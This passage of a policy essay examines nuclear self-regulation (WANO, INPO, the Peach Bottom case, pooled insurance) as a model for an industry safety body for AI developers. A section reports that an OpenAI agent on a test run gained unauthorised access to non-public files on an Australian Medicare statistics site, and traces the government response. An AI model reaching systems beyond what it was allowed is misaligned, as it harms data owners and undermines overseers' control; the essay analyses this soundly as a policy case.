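WANO's members promised to widen its peer reviews to include emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of plant design. WANO (2015) reported that reviewers had covered emergency preparedness since April 2013 and that the reviews also included fuel storage. Severe accidents took longer. In 2018 Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that WANO had published a self-assessment guide for plants and would add severe accidents to its performance objectives that year.

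Design proved the hardest subject for WANO, and it mattered most at Fukushima. In 2011 Stricker proposed that reviews should examine how robust a plant's design was. By 2013 WANO had still not settled how far to go, and said it had to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which aspects to evaluate. In 2018 Prozesky stressed that WANO neither evaluates a plant's design nor recommends changes to it. Reviewers instead look at how the operator manages the design, including who is responsible for it and how the company keeps track of the conditions the plant must withstand. A team working this way might have asked TEPCO what it had done about the 2008 simulations, if somebody had mentioned them, but it would not have told TEPCO that the plant stood too low.

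Seventeen nuclear experts and former regulators from 11 countries wanted more. In 2011, they wrote to the IAEA to call for tests of whether the world's reactors could survive extreme earthquakes, floods, or both at once, according to Scientific American's *International Panel Calls for Tougher "Stress Tests" of Nuclear Power Safety Systems*. These tests would assess the plant itself, which WANO's reviews still don't do.

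WANO cut the time between reviews from six years to four, with a follow-up visit after two. It now describes the four-year cycle as normal practice, and the interval matches INPO's, which used to be shorter than WANO's. The Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres needed more people for this, and WANO as a whole more than doubled its staff. It also began to accept some reviews by other bodies, such as INPO, in place of its own so that plants would not have to host two teams. More frequent reviews help only with problems reviewers can see, and they could not see TEPCO's main mistake.

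WANO's members agreed that it would review the head office of every operator within six years, and every six years after that. Prozesky reported in 2018 that every member had now had one of these corporate reviews. Reviewing head offices makes sense because people who rarely work at the plant decide how much to spend and what risks to accept, and TEPCO's head office left the company's tsunami estimates unresolved. But WANO had already given TEPCO a corporate review before the accident. The reform extended these reviews to every member without making clear what the review teams should do differently.

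WANO did its first pre-startup reviews of new reactors in 2003, at Khmelnytskyy and Rivne in Ukraine. After Fukushima, it made these reviews an obligation for every member. By mid-2013 it had done 13 since 2011, including one at Bushehr in Iran, and had scheduled five more. It opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to be near the reactors China was building, and closed it in November 2019, according to WANO (2019).

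A team usually arrives one or two months before the operator loads the first fuel, after tests that bring the reactor's systems up to operating temperature. WANO's 2025 guide for plants about to start up says that before the reactor's first chain reaction, the operator should correct any gap that clearly threatens nuclear safety. The timing lets reviewers see real equipment and trained crews, but the site, foundations and seawall height were settled years earlier.

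Since September 2014 WANO has graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company's chief executive receives the grade and can use it to compare the plant with the standard elsewhere and decide where to spend money. WANO borrowed the practice from INPO, which had already graded US plants for decades. Prozesky described the grade as a measure of a plant's safety relative to the rest of the industry. A relative grade helps identify plants that lag behind, but it can't reveal a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

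WANO tightened its control over what members do with its warnings, which had been the weak point in the Blayais case. In 2011 it issued three reports on Fukushima, covering the damage to the reactors, the cooling of used fuel and a long loss of power. According to Felgate, every member had to act urgently and tell WANO what it had done and which gaps it had found. WANO analysed the replies, sent the analysis to all members and had its peer reviewers check the results at the plants. An operator could no longer decide in private that a report did not apply to it, at least for these three reports.

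It is less clear what happens to a member that refuses to comply. *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011), on Michele Kearney's news blog Nuclear Wire, reported that sanctions would apply. Stricker (2012) set out the action plan in *A stronger need for safety, a stronger need for WANO*, a paper for an IAEA conference fourteen months later, but did not list any sanctions. WANO's 2015 account of its twelve projects did not list any either. The 17 experts had asked the IAEA to consider making peer reviews compulsory, but WANO's reviews still rest on an obligation that companies accept when they choose to join.

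The members also promised more "visibility and transparency". WANO has since improved its public website and begun sending members' chief executives a short report when a newsworthy event occurs. It had sent 15 by 2015. WANO uses "transparency" to mean that members share information with one another. Asmolov said at a conference in June 2012 that WANO should also publish its peer reviews. Régaldo refused, telling Dalrymple that people "say things differently when they know what they say is public".

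WANO also agreed to have its London office and regional centres assessed every four years, to make their reviews more consistent. It completed the first round in 2012 and checked progress in 2014. Régaldo would not release those results either.

Prozesky concluded in 2018 that WANO and its members had delivered all twelve projects, that members had made some 6,000 safety improvements, and that nuclear safety had improved overall. The first claim fits the record if one accepts the scaled-down design project as delivered. The 6,000 improvements show a great deal of activity, but Prozesky did not say how much any of them reduced the risk of an accident.

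### Monitoring between visits

Even on a four-year cycle, a plant can decline unnoticed for a long time between reviews. WANO has collected performance figures from its members since 1990 and has now built a more ambitious system on them, called enhanced performance monitoring. The system covered more than 400 reactors at the end of 2025 (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, called it "one of the most significant changes" in WANO's support for plants.

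The system tracks about 60 indicators and gives each member a quarterly assessment and forecast of its plant's performance. Some indicators, such as the maintenance backlog, are meant to worsen before safety does. AI tools, some developed by WANO, analyse 35 years of peer review results and use machine learning to make the forecasts. A member that sees a decline can ask for help, and WANO can send its limited staff to the plants that need them most. The four-yearly visits continue. WANO planned to discuss how to sustain the system at its general meeting in Tokyo in September 2026. It is also turning its Shanghai office into a fifth regional centre, which would serve one of the fastest-growing parts of the industry.

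The monitoring resembles INPO's approach since 2014, and it should help with the most common problem, a gradual decline in a plant's standards. It would probably have done little at Fukushima, because data such as maintenance backlogs can't predict the height of a tsunami. INPO's team found that the plant was in good condition on the morning of the earthquake, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. Software trained on past peer reviews also learns mostly from what earlier reviewers examined, and for the first two decades they seldom examined the hazards a plant was built to withstand.

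## Shared reputation and competition between members

Most of the companies that founded INPO and WANO had no part in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They acted because they expected the public and the government to turn against every operator after an accident at one. The case for an INPO for AI depends on the assumption that an accident at one frontier developer would hurt the others in the same way. It may, but these developers also sell competing products, so an accident at one could send customers to the others.

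### Hostages of each other

An industry has a shared reputation when one firm's accident damages public trust in every firm and affects how all of them are regulated. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this condition, and the image came from the utilities themselves. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), which compares nuclear power with banking, quotes a speech in which Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told the heads of other nuclear utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

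Every firm in an industry benefits from a shared reputation, including those that did nothing to earn it, and no firm can protect it alone. Ordinary goodwill, by contrast, is the trust a company has earned from its own customers, and when the company loses it, a competitor usually gains.

Shared reputation also differs from joint liability, under which the law makes several companies pay for harm that one of them caused. US nuclear operators have both. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in 1975 Congress made operators share the cost of any very large accident, but that they did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, studies how insurance could make frontier developers more careful. After the accident, new safety requirements, delays and public opposition hurt many utilities, most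 of which owed nothing to anyone living near the plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought that the reaction had kept the US industry from expanding for more than three decades, although utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident.

One firm's accident hurts the others more if the public can do without the industry. Taylor and Wolak pointed out that governments can close nuclear plants because there are other ways to generate electricity. After Fukushima, several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power, and Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years. Banks face less of this danger. Voters were angry with Wall Street after the 2008 crisis, but most people regard finance as essential to the economy, which limited the damage to the industry as a whole. Taylor and Wolak concluded that banks had lacked the incentive that made utilities restrain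 one another.

A disaster at one AI developer may or may not hurt the others. Trout observes that US administrations of both parties increasingly treat the AI industry as critical to national security and the economy. A government that holds this view might protect developers after a disaster. Developers who expect protection have less reason to fear a backlash, and so less reason to worry about one another's mistakes.

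An association of firms that depend on one another's reputations has a motive to hide safety problems as well as to fix them. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. The companies settled abruptly. Trout writes that other plant owners had pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity. Keeping evidence out of court protected the industry's reputation without making any plant safer.

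### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry of five firms, with figures invented for illustration, a severe accident costs the firm that has it $10 billion. It also costs each of the four rivals $4 billion, through stricter rules and lost public trust. A firm can spend $150 million on a precaution that cuts its chance of an accident by one percentage point, say from 3 percent to 2 percent.

The precaution would cost the owner $150 million and save it an expected $100 million (one percent of $10 billion), so the owner skips it. The industry as a whole would lose $26 billion in an accident, so the precaution is worth $260 million to the five firms together, well above its cost.

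If each rival also picks up customers worth $3 billion after the accident, the accident costs each rival only $1 billion, and the precaution is worth only $140 million to the industry.

| | Rivals win no customers | Each rival wins $3 billion in customers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident's cost to the owner | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Accident's net cost to each rival | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Accident's net cost to the industry | $26 billion | $14 billion |
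| Value of the precaution to the owner | $100 million | $100 million |
| Value to the four rivals together | $160 million | $40 million |
| Value to the industry | $260 million | $140 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $150 million | $150 million |

The rivals together gain $12 billion, which is more than the owner loses. That can happen if the accident weakens a competitor enough for the others to raise their prices.

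The left-hand column shows why firms might want a joint body. The precaution would cost the owner $50 million more than the owner would gain from it. Each of the four rivals would gain $40 million, so none would cover the owner's loss alone. Together they would gain $160 million, so they could either contribute $12.5 million each or threaten the owner with a penalty of more than $50 million. An organisation like INPO lets them find out that the owner has skipped the precaution and press it to change its mind.

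In the right-hand column that reason is gone, because the rivals together gain $40 million, less than the $50 million needed to persuade the owner. Their gain falls below $50 million once each rival expects to win more than $2.75 billion in customers. Above $4 billion, the rivals would profit from the accident.

The result also depends on what the firms believe. If they think the precaution cuts the risk by only half a percentage point, they will value it at $130 million for the industry, even when nobody gains customers, and will not take it. People in an industry that has never had a severe accident can easily underestimate the benefit in this way.

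The example counts only the firms' own money. If the accident also did outsiders $20 billion of damage that no firm had to pay for, preventing that damage would be worth $200 million, enough on its own to justify the precaution. The firms in the right-hand column would still have no reason to insist on it, and only a government could require it.

### Regulated monopolies and competing power companies

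US utilities in 1979 were close to the left-hand column. Each was the only seller of electricity to customers in its territory, and regulators set its prices to cover its reasonable costs. A utility could show visitors how it planned repairs without losing customers, and it could usually recover the cost of better training through its prices. Taylor and Wolak add that price regulation left utilities little to gain from taking risks. A utility that pushed a reactor past its safe limits would have earned nothing extra and would have lost heavily in an accident.

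A sceptic could conclude that only regulated monopolies can share what they know about safety. Changes in the US electricity market later provided something close to a test of this. From the late 1990s, many states replaced regulated prices with competitive wholesale markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that depended on the market price.

Market prices can reward risk-taking. Taylor and Wolak put the running cost of a nuclear plant at about $15 per megawatt-hour and average wholesale prices at $50 to $60. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts would earn around $40,000 an hour above its running costs at average prices, and almost $3 million an hour at the Texas peak. Taylor and Wolak worried that an owner might keep an ageing reactor running through such a period even if it should be shut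 down for safety reasons.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, checked whether safety had suffered by comparing changes in the sold reactors' records after the sales with changes in the other reactors' records over the same years. This removes nationwide trends, and she also adjusted for differences such as size and technology. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they point towards better safety, even though the sold reactors were also producing much more electricity.

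Hausman (2014) suggested an explanation in a London School of Economics blog post. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so in a competitive market an owner loses a large profit every day a plant is offline. Safety incidents can lead to long shutdowns, so the owner has a reason to prevent them. A regulated utility that could recover its costs anyway had less reason to do so. Hausman noted that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs. She also noted that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study relies on less serious events that probably rise and fall with it.

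Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, after correcting what they considered flaws in the data and method. They found much smaller effects, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, the sales had no statistically significant effect on initiating events. Hausman (2019) responded in a *Comment* in the same journal. The disagreement is about whether competition made the reactors safer, and neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

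Peer review also continued after the change. The independent power producers belong to INPO too, and they still lend it staff and admit its teams, so the sceptic's claim is too strong.

Restructuring exposed nuclear operators to market prices, but it did not make them rivals in the way that AI developers are. In most hours a plant with higher running costs, often a gas plant, sets the wholesale price, and every nuclear plant sells all it can produce at that price. An operator that teaches another to refuel a reactor faster therefore loses almost nothing. And an accident at one plant does not send its customers to another nuclear company.

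Mergers also made cooperation easier. According to Taylor and Wolak, 101 utilities owned a share in a nuclear plant at the end of 1991, and two decades later ten companies owned more than 70 percent of the industry's capacity. A company with many plants bears more of the harm from an accident at any one of them. If three of the five firms in the example merged, an accident would cost the merged company $18 billion, the precaution would be worth $180 million to it, and it would pay for the precaution without outside pressure.

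### Airlines and reactor startups

Airlines are a harder test, because passengers can choose between them. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that airlines know the whole industry suffers if the public distrusts any one company. In the 1950s, only one American in five was willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991, airlines were operating ten to twenty times as many flights and had four or five major accidents a year. Better aircraft and stricter oversight account for much of the improvement, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of cooperation between airlines.

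US airlines have competed on fares and routes since Congress deregulated them in 1978, but since 2007 many have pooled flight recordings and confidential crew reports in a programme led by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the names. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's, for instance on how often its aircraft approach a runway too fast, without learning which rival did worse. The FAA has also agreed not to punish most mistakes it learns about this way.

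Airlines can do this because safety data reveal little about the things they compete on, such as fares and schedules, and because a neutral body acts as an intermediary. Contributing anonymous records to a database is also easier than hosting a peer review, in which a competitor's managers watch work for two weeks. AI developers would probably find it easier to agree on a shared incident database than on visiting teams, but the database would not show them whether a particular developer was careless.

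The nuclear industry itself now has prospective members who are less willing to join INPO than its founders were. Dozens of organisations, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, are trying to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. The others did not answer the question or did not reply.

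Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced the gains in reliability that established operators credit to it. These companies are also in a hurry, because President Trump set the programme a goal of having reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. They have less to lose from an accident, too, since a startup with no operating plants risks its investors' money and an established operator risks a fleet. INPO executive Jeff Place warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if the nuclear community does not come together, and most of that risk would fall on INPO's existing members.

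The startups may have better reasons than haste for not joining yet. Aalo's adviser said that it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO also developed its methods around large conventional reactors, and many of the new designs exist only on paper, so there is no plant to review. Eleven suppliers had joined the programme by April, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. The startups' hesitation is a reason for concern about new entrants, but it does not yet show that companies will run commercial reactors outside INPO. If they do, the established members will have little direct power over them and will have to rely on insurers and the NRC.

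### The race among AI developers

Competition gives AI developers some reasons to be careful. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from those that hurt outsiders. When a chatbot invents facts, customers notice, and a developer that solved the problem would win business from its competitors. But few customers will choose a model because it is slightly less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The market therefore does little to reward work on the rare, severe harms that an INPO for AI would aim to prevent.

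Competition for market share also weakens the incentive to protect a shared reputation. Trout argues that the heads of leading developers believe the company that builds the most powerful AI first will shape the future. Many of these companies are startups that lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Such a company faces a more pressing danger from falling behind than from a catastrophe that may never happen.

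Trout argues that developers neglect the worst risks. He cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that some had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers said that safety research deserved more priority, though the survey does not measure what companies spend on safety.

Delay is often the largest cost of a precaution. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, and customers who go elsewhere in the meantime do not return. Three more weeks of testing would then cost $150 million in lost revenue, the same as the precaution in the example, not counting the testers' pay.

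Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, makes the same argument from recent events in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for its new models, saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice. This conclusion relies on Anthropic's own explanation, and a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has an incentive to blame its rivals. Still, if the explanation is true, a common standard could solve the problem, since a developer gives up less by waiting when its competitors have to wait too.

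Trout argues that competition and a shared reputation together create a free-rider problem. One careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation but would bear only part of the loss, while its competitors bore the rest. Each developer therefore has an incentive to save money on safety and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. Drawing on nuclear power, Trout concludes that developers need some way to police one another. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which several developers share safety information, might be the start of such a body but has a very long way to go.

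The free-rider argument assumes that one developer's accident would hurt the others on balance. If the others would gain enough customers to make up for the damage, the industry moves to the right-hand column and the argument for mutual policing weakens. Trout does not quantify either effect. He notes that economists generally find that reputation disciplines firms less as competition grows, whether each firm has its own reputation or they all share one.

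Developers could also make a disastrous mistake without being selfish. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, which concerns well-meaning people who can each act alone. If five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous model is 41 percent. With ten developers it is 65 percent. Peer review could help even among companies that distrust each other's motives, because a reviewer from another developer might catch the error, unless both companies had the same blind spot.

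Peer review is also harder in AI because safety knowledge often has commercial value. Training a model on human judgements of its answers began partly as safety research and became one of the main techniques for making chatbots useful enough to sell. A reviewer who studied how a rival had made its model follow instructions would learn something valuable to their own company. Trout points out that companies have less reason to pay for research that competitors can copy freely, so a joint body might help by sharing the cost. That works best for research that all members would be willing to publish, but a reviewer would often need to see details of an unreleased model that its developer would want to keep secret.

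### Antitrust law

Developers that want to cooperate also have to consider antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. US courts generally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the motive, and private parties who win such a case can recover three times their losses. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected oil companies to want assurances about antitrust before they joined a safety body.

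The antitrust risk depends on what the body does. Warning competitors about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards bears little resemblance to cartel behaviour, and competitors in many industries agree on common testing methods. An agreement that nobody will release a model until the others approve it looks much more like restricting output. Reviewers would also have to avoid learning a rival's prices or launch dates. A company that lost access to insurance or computing power for failing a review could accuse its competitors of organising a boycott. Antitrust law is therefore a larger obstacle to release approvals and penalties, which would give reviews force, than to sharing information.

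Congress has protected some kinds of cooperation before. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the antitrust risk for companies that carry out joint research and notify the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, although Congress set it to expire after ten years. Both laws offer a pattern for AI, but Congress did not design either to let competitors jointly decide when a product is safe enough to sell.

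In April 2026 Thomas proposed a broader antitrust exemption. Congress would require the largest developers to join a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers in this way, sets common standards for more than 3,000 competing firms without exposing them to antitrust claims. Trout suggests that a well-designed insurance requirement could provide similar protection. Thomas wrote as if developers still lacked such an exemption. He also described California's SB 813, a then-pending bill that would give legal benefits to developers whose models pass an independent check. Those benefits concern liability for harm, so they would not settle the antitrust question.

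Developers should not treat antitrust law as a reason to do nothing in the meantime, because a company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. A company that doesn't want competitors reviewing its practices may also use the law as an excuse.

### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. The breach is a small test of whether one developer's accident harms the others. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was on a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file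 names, but that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that some of the files were not public and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had criticised the company's response.

The government's response extended beyond OpenAI. Within days it was considering mandatory reporting for AI companies in general, and the breach had increased scrutiny of approvals for new data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).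 The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If Parliament passes these measures, Google and Anthropic will have to obey them in Australia, although neither was involved in the breach. Shared reputation affected regulation in much the same way after Three Mile Island, when the NRC tightened its requirements for every plant. No injuries have been reported from the breach, and Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on public health, so the harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how strongly a government will react.

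The evidence for the other half, public trust, is much thinner. None of these reports describes customers leaving OpenAI's competitors because of what OpenAI's agent did. They also don't show customers moving to those competitors, which would be the first sign of the effects in the right-hand column.

The cost to rivals also looks modest so far. A duty to report incidents costs little compared with the plant changes US utilities had to make after 1979, and Australia is one market among many. Delays to data centres could cost more, because developers need them to train and run their models. Some of the pressure for reform may also have come from criticism of the government's own handling of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

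Some competitors might welcome the new rules. A developer that reports its own incidents can currently look less safe than one that reports none. If the rules require every developer to report incidents, careful developers lose that disadvantage, and a rival's accident will have improved their position.

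## What makes operators act on a review

INPO cannot fine a plant or close it. An operator that dislikes a review can ignore it and keep generating electricity, and in the mid-1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company came close to doing so. INPO depends on others to get operators to act on its reviews: the heads of other utilities, the operator's directors, its insurer, the board that accredits its training, and the NRC.

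### Ratings among chief executives

INPO holds a conference for utility chief executives each year, usually in November. The Deepwater Horizon commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes the conference's most sensitive session. INPO's president takes the chief executives, 26 of them in 2011, into a private room and tells them the rating of every plant in the country. Anyone whose plant is rated 4 must explain why on the spot. Those with poor ratings usually also describe what they are doing to improve. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants rated 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

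Sharing ratings at a yearly meeting of nuclear executives works partly because the other executives can tell a real plan from a vague promise, and an accident at the weak plant would hurt them too. They sometimes offer to lend the struggling company experienced staff. Because the ratings are confidential, a bad one lowers an executive's standing among colleagues without alarming investors or the public. But this pressure works only if the executive cares about it, and one who thinks INPO is mistaken only has to sit through an uncomfortable meeting once a year.

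### Directors, insurers and accreditors

If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can write to the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. INPO wrote to Philadelphia Electric's directors after warning the company's management for more than two years.

NEIL, which insures owners against their own losses from an accident, including plant damage, decontamination and long interruptions, adds financial pressure. Because NEIL requires INPO membership, an owner that left INPO would have to tell the insurer promptly and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. No owner had tried this by 2011, but the Deepwater Horizon commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did. NEIL's staff visit INPO at least once a year to see the ratings but cannot take copies. Owners of top-rated plants pay lower premiums, though the commission gave no figure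 for the discount. The threat of losing cover is probably the stronger pressure, because an uninsured owner would have to pay for a wrecked reactor alone.

Trout thinks it matters that the operators own NEIL. Before Three Mile Island, they already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers that inspects plants and charges riskier ones higher premiums. Trout takes the fact that the accident still happened as a sign that a mutual insurer, which its customers own, is better at making firms restrain one another. One accident is weak evidence for that, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the commercial insurers.

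Training accreditation has force mainly because the NRC accepts it. A utility that lost accreditation would have to satisfy the NRC some other way. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. As of 2011, INPO met with the agency four times a year to discuss general trends and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. This gives operators a reason to fix problems while they are still confidential.

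### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned it jointly with three other utilities. The fullest record of what went wrong there is a letter that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The letter gives INPO's account, but the company did not dispute it. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC and said that it raised no new substantive issues and that senior management accepted full responsibility.

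The warnings began in December 1984, when INPO's reviewers found performance declining. They told the chief executive, James Everett, and Austin, who was also chief operating officer, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers believed the head office would overrule them if they enforced higher standards. INPO came back a year later, sooner than usual, and found the same problems. It gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that Pate sent Everett a special letter. In April he met Everett and Austin privately, after operators mishandled the rods that control the reactor. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them.

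The NRC's assessment of June 1986 similarly criticised ineffective managers and their defensive attitude. The agency's senior staff official wrote to Everett, and its chairman met him in November. The company responded with two improvement programmes and a reorganisation, and INPO raised the rating to 4 that autumn. Austin later conceded that none of this had changed attitudes at the plant.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988).

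The company's investigation produced allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty at some time. At least one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others reported video games and rubber-band fights.

INPO had been warning the company for 27 months by then. The plant had run for more than a year after receiving a 5, so the rating did not trigger a shutdown. INPO's reviewers had correctly diagnosed weak supervision, but Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators in connection with the NRC's order. The engineers saw more because they worked on the shifts for months.

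The shutdown did not immediately change the head office either. At Everett's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC in August 1987 without properly consulting the panel. Pate told the board's committee that the head office had not changed its approach and that any improvements were unlikely to last. Austin replied that a consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems began at the head office, and that he had told the company so weeks earlier. At a public meeting on 14 September, the NRC also rejected the company's account.

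INPO evaluated the plant that month and gave it another 5. When its team presented further findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see its records of the investigation. Pate insisted, and INPO found that the misconduct was worse than the company had admitted.

In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but apparently nobody at the head office. He warned that moving the same managers into new positions would not work, and urged the directors to bring in outsiders. He also asked Everett to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman.

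Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local advocacy group. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April (NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988)). His successor, Joseph Paquette, came back from another utility, and the new head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, had been on loan from a third. Paquette soon confirmed to the NRC that its shutdown order had been necessary (NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988)). In August the NRC imposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and the company decided not to contest it (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The shutdown had cost far more, with a reported loss of $58 million by January 1988, according to TMIA.

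### Did INPO remove the executives?

Trout writes in a footnote citing Rees that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of the two executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letters support only part of this. INPO pressed the board to hold the head office to account, and Austin resigned five days after forwarding INPO's criticism. But Pate asked Everett in writing to share the letter, and the company itself sent it to the NRC. The information that led to the shutdown came from the General Electric engineers, which also contradicts the Deepwater Horizon commission's account that INPO's concerns prompted the order.

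Rees spoke to people in the industry and may have heard of private contacts that the letters leave out. But INPO did not need to leak anything. It had asked the company to share the critical report with the NRC, and the company could hardly refuse because it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

The company was under other pressure too. The plant had been closed for ten months, and Pennsylvania's governor had petitioned the NRC for public hearings on the company's management. INPO's letter probably determined when the executives left, and it helped make their departure the remedy. But they probably would not have left over the same letter if the plant had still been running.

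The insurer, NEIL, seems to have played little part. In November 1984 Philadelphia Electric had told INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of its plants, as NEIL required for cover. NEIL was therefore entitled to the bad reports from the start, but Pate's list of 31 events includes no action by it.

### Does peer pressure need a regulator?

Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argued that other scholars had dismissed self-regulation too quickly. They attributed its successes partly to moral standards that an industry's members come to share, and partly to pressure from governments and other outsiders. People who study INPO disagree about how much each matters. Trout thinks outside pressure matters more, and cites their article for the claim that self-regulation lasts only under a constant threat of stricter rules.

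The Peach Bottom case supports Trout's argument, with the complication that the NRC's warnings failed for more than two years, as INPO's private warnings did. The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984, before it sent the critical assessment and its chairman met Everett. The company took both bodies seriously enough to write improvement plans, but losing the use of the plant finally forced it to change.

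The NRC's order was not enough by itself either, since the same executives were still in charge nine months later. Besides the company's fine, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) proposed action against individual members of the shift crews, not the executives. INPO took the case against the executives to the directors, who could replace them. It could speak with some authority because it was not defending a legal case and had been inside the company's head office.

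The best argument that peer pressure works on its own is that managers of plants with an INPO rating of 2 still work towards a 1. The NRC would never close such a plant, so fear of the regulator cannot explain their effort. Professional pride might, but so might money, because a better rating lowers the insurance premium and a well-run plant has fewer interruptions. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

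Peer pressure therefore probably works without much help on operators that already want to do well. Operators that don't are also the most likely to have an accident, and INPO needed the NRC to move them. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that Peach Bottom became a symbol of INPO's power in the industry. Much of that power depended on the NRC, but executives who remembered the case had reason to answer INPO's letters sooner.

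### Pooled liability and the Price-Anderson Act

Financial pressure might take the place of a regulator's if every operator had to pay for the others' accidents. US law has required something like this since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act. Congress had passed the act in 1957 because utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. It made operators carry liability insurance, limited how much they could owe, and had the government cover some of the losses beyond the insurance. Under the amendment, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every operator in the country must pay a share of the excess, up to a limit.

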